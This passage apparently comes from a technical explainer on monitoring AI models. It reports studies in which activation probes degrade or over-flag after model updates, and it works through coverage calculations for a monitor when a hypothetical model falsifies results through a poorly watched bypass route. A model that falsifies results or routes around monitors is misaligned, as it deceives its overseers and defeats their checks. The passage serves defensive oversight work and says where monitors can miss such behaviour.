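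Updates can also affect how well a monitor reads a signal that is still there. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for harmful requests, private information, high-stakes situations and refusal on two open models. Duan then updated the models and tested the unchanged probes in 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer and update. Storing the model's numbers less precisely lowered AUC by 0.05 or more in 1 to 3 percent of combinations, while fine-tuning did so in 43 to 54 percent.

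Falls of that size occurred in 57 percent of combinations for private information but only 8 percent for refusal. When Duan retrained the probes on the updated models, they recovered most of the lost performance, so the information had usually survived in a direction the original probes did not read. The study did not test whether any behaviour had changed its route.

AUROC can also stay almost unchanged while a monitor starts flagging far more harmless prompts than intended. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts and then updated the model. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 across their 18 main comparisons.

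AUROC depends only on how the scores rank, so it does not change if an update raises every score by the same amount, even though more prompts then cross the threshold. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts returned this share to its target in all nine comparisons from the first phase of the study. Resetting the threshold requires no new labels, but it does not show how much harmful behaviour the monitor still catches. To measure that, an overseer needs examples of the behaviour from the updated model.

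### A coverage calculation with two routes

Suppose a model can falsify results through M or through R. Let s_M and s_R be the shares of falsifications that use each route in deployment, and d_M and d_R the monitor's detection rates for them. If every falsification uses one route or the other, then

coverage = s_M d_M + s_R d_R

Suppose the monitor catches 90 percent of falsifications that run through M and 20 percent of those that run through R, because M is sometimes active as a by-product when the model uses R. If 80 percent of falsifications use M and 20 percent use R, coverage is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. The monitor therefore misses 240 out of 1,000 falsifications, and two thirds of those misses run through R, although R accounts for only a fifth of all falsifications.

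A set of test prompts cannot reveal the share that uses R in deployment. The table shows how coverage depends on that share, for three possible detection rates on R:

| Share of falsifications that use R | Coverage if the monitor catches none of them | If it catches 20% | If it catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 81% | 83% | 90% |
| 20% | 72% | 76% | 90% |
| 50% | 45% | 55% | 90% |
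| 80% | 18% | 34% | 90% |
| 100% | 0% | 20% | 90% |

If the overseer knows that the monitor catches 20 percent of falsifications through R but knows nothing about how common they are, coverage could be anywhere from 20 to 90 percent. In the last column, their share makes no difference because the monitor detects both routes equally well. A bypass therefore reduces coverage only to the extent that the monitor detects it less well than the other route.

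The clamp test cannot supply the missing share, because it measures how much the falsification rate changes on chosen prompts. The trigger may be more or less common in real tasks than in those prompts, and a single falsification may depend on both routes.

An overseer can estimate coverage more directly by checking a random sample of runs that the monitor did not flag. Suppose that in a million runs the monitor catches 760 falsifications and flags 1.01 percent of harmless runs, producing about 10,000 false alarms. (At 15.12 percent, the worst rate Shire and Kim found, there would be about 151,000.) The overseer thoroughly checks a random 3,000 of the unflagged runs and finds no falsifications. By the 3/n rule, up to 0.1 percent of the roughly 989,000 unflagged runs could still contain one. The monitor may therefore have missed as many as 990 falsifications, so coverage could be as low as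 760/(760 + 990), or 43 percent.

Checking more runs would narrow the range, but thorough checks take a lot of work. Lesion results can help the overseer decide which runs to check. If falsification persists mainly on certain kinds of task after M is lesioned, the overseer can check more unflagged runs of those kinds, then weight the results by how common each kind is in use.
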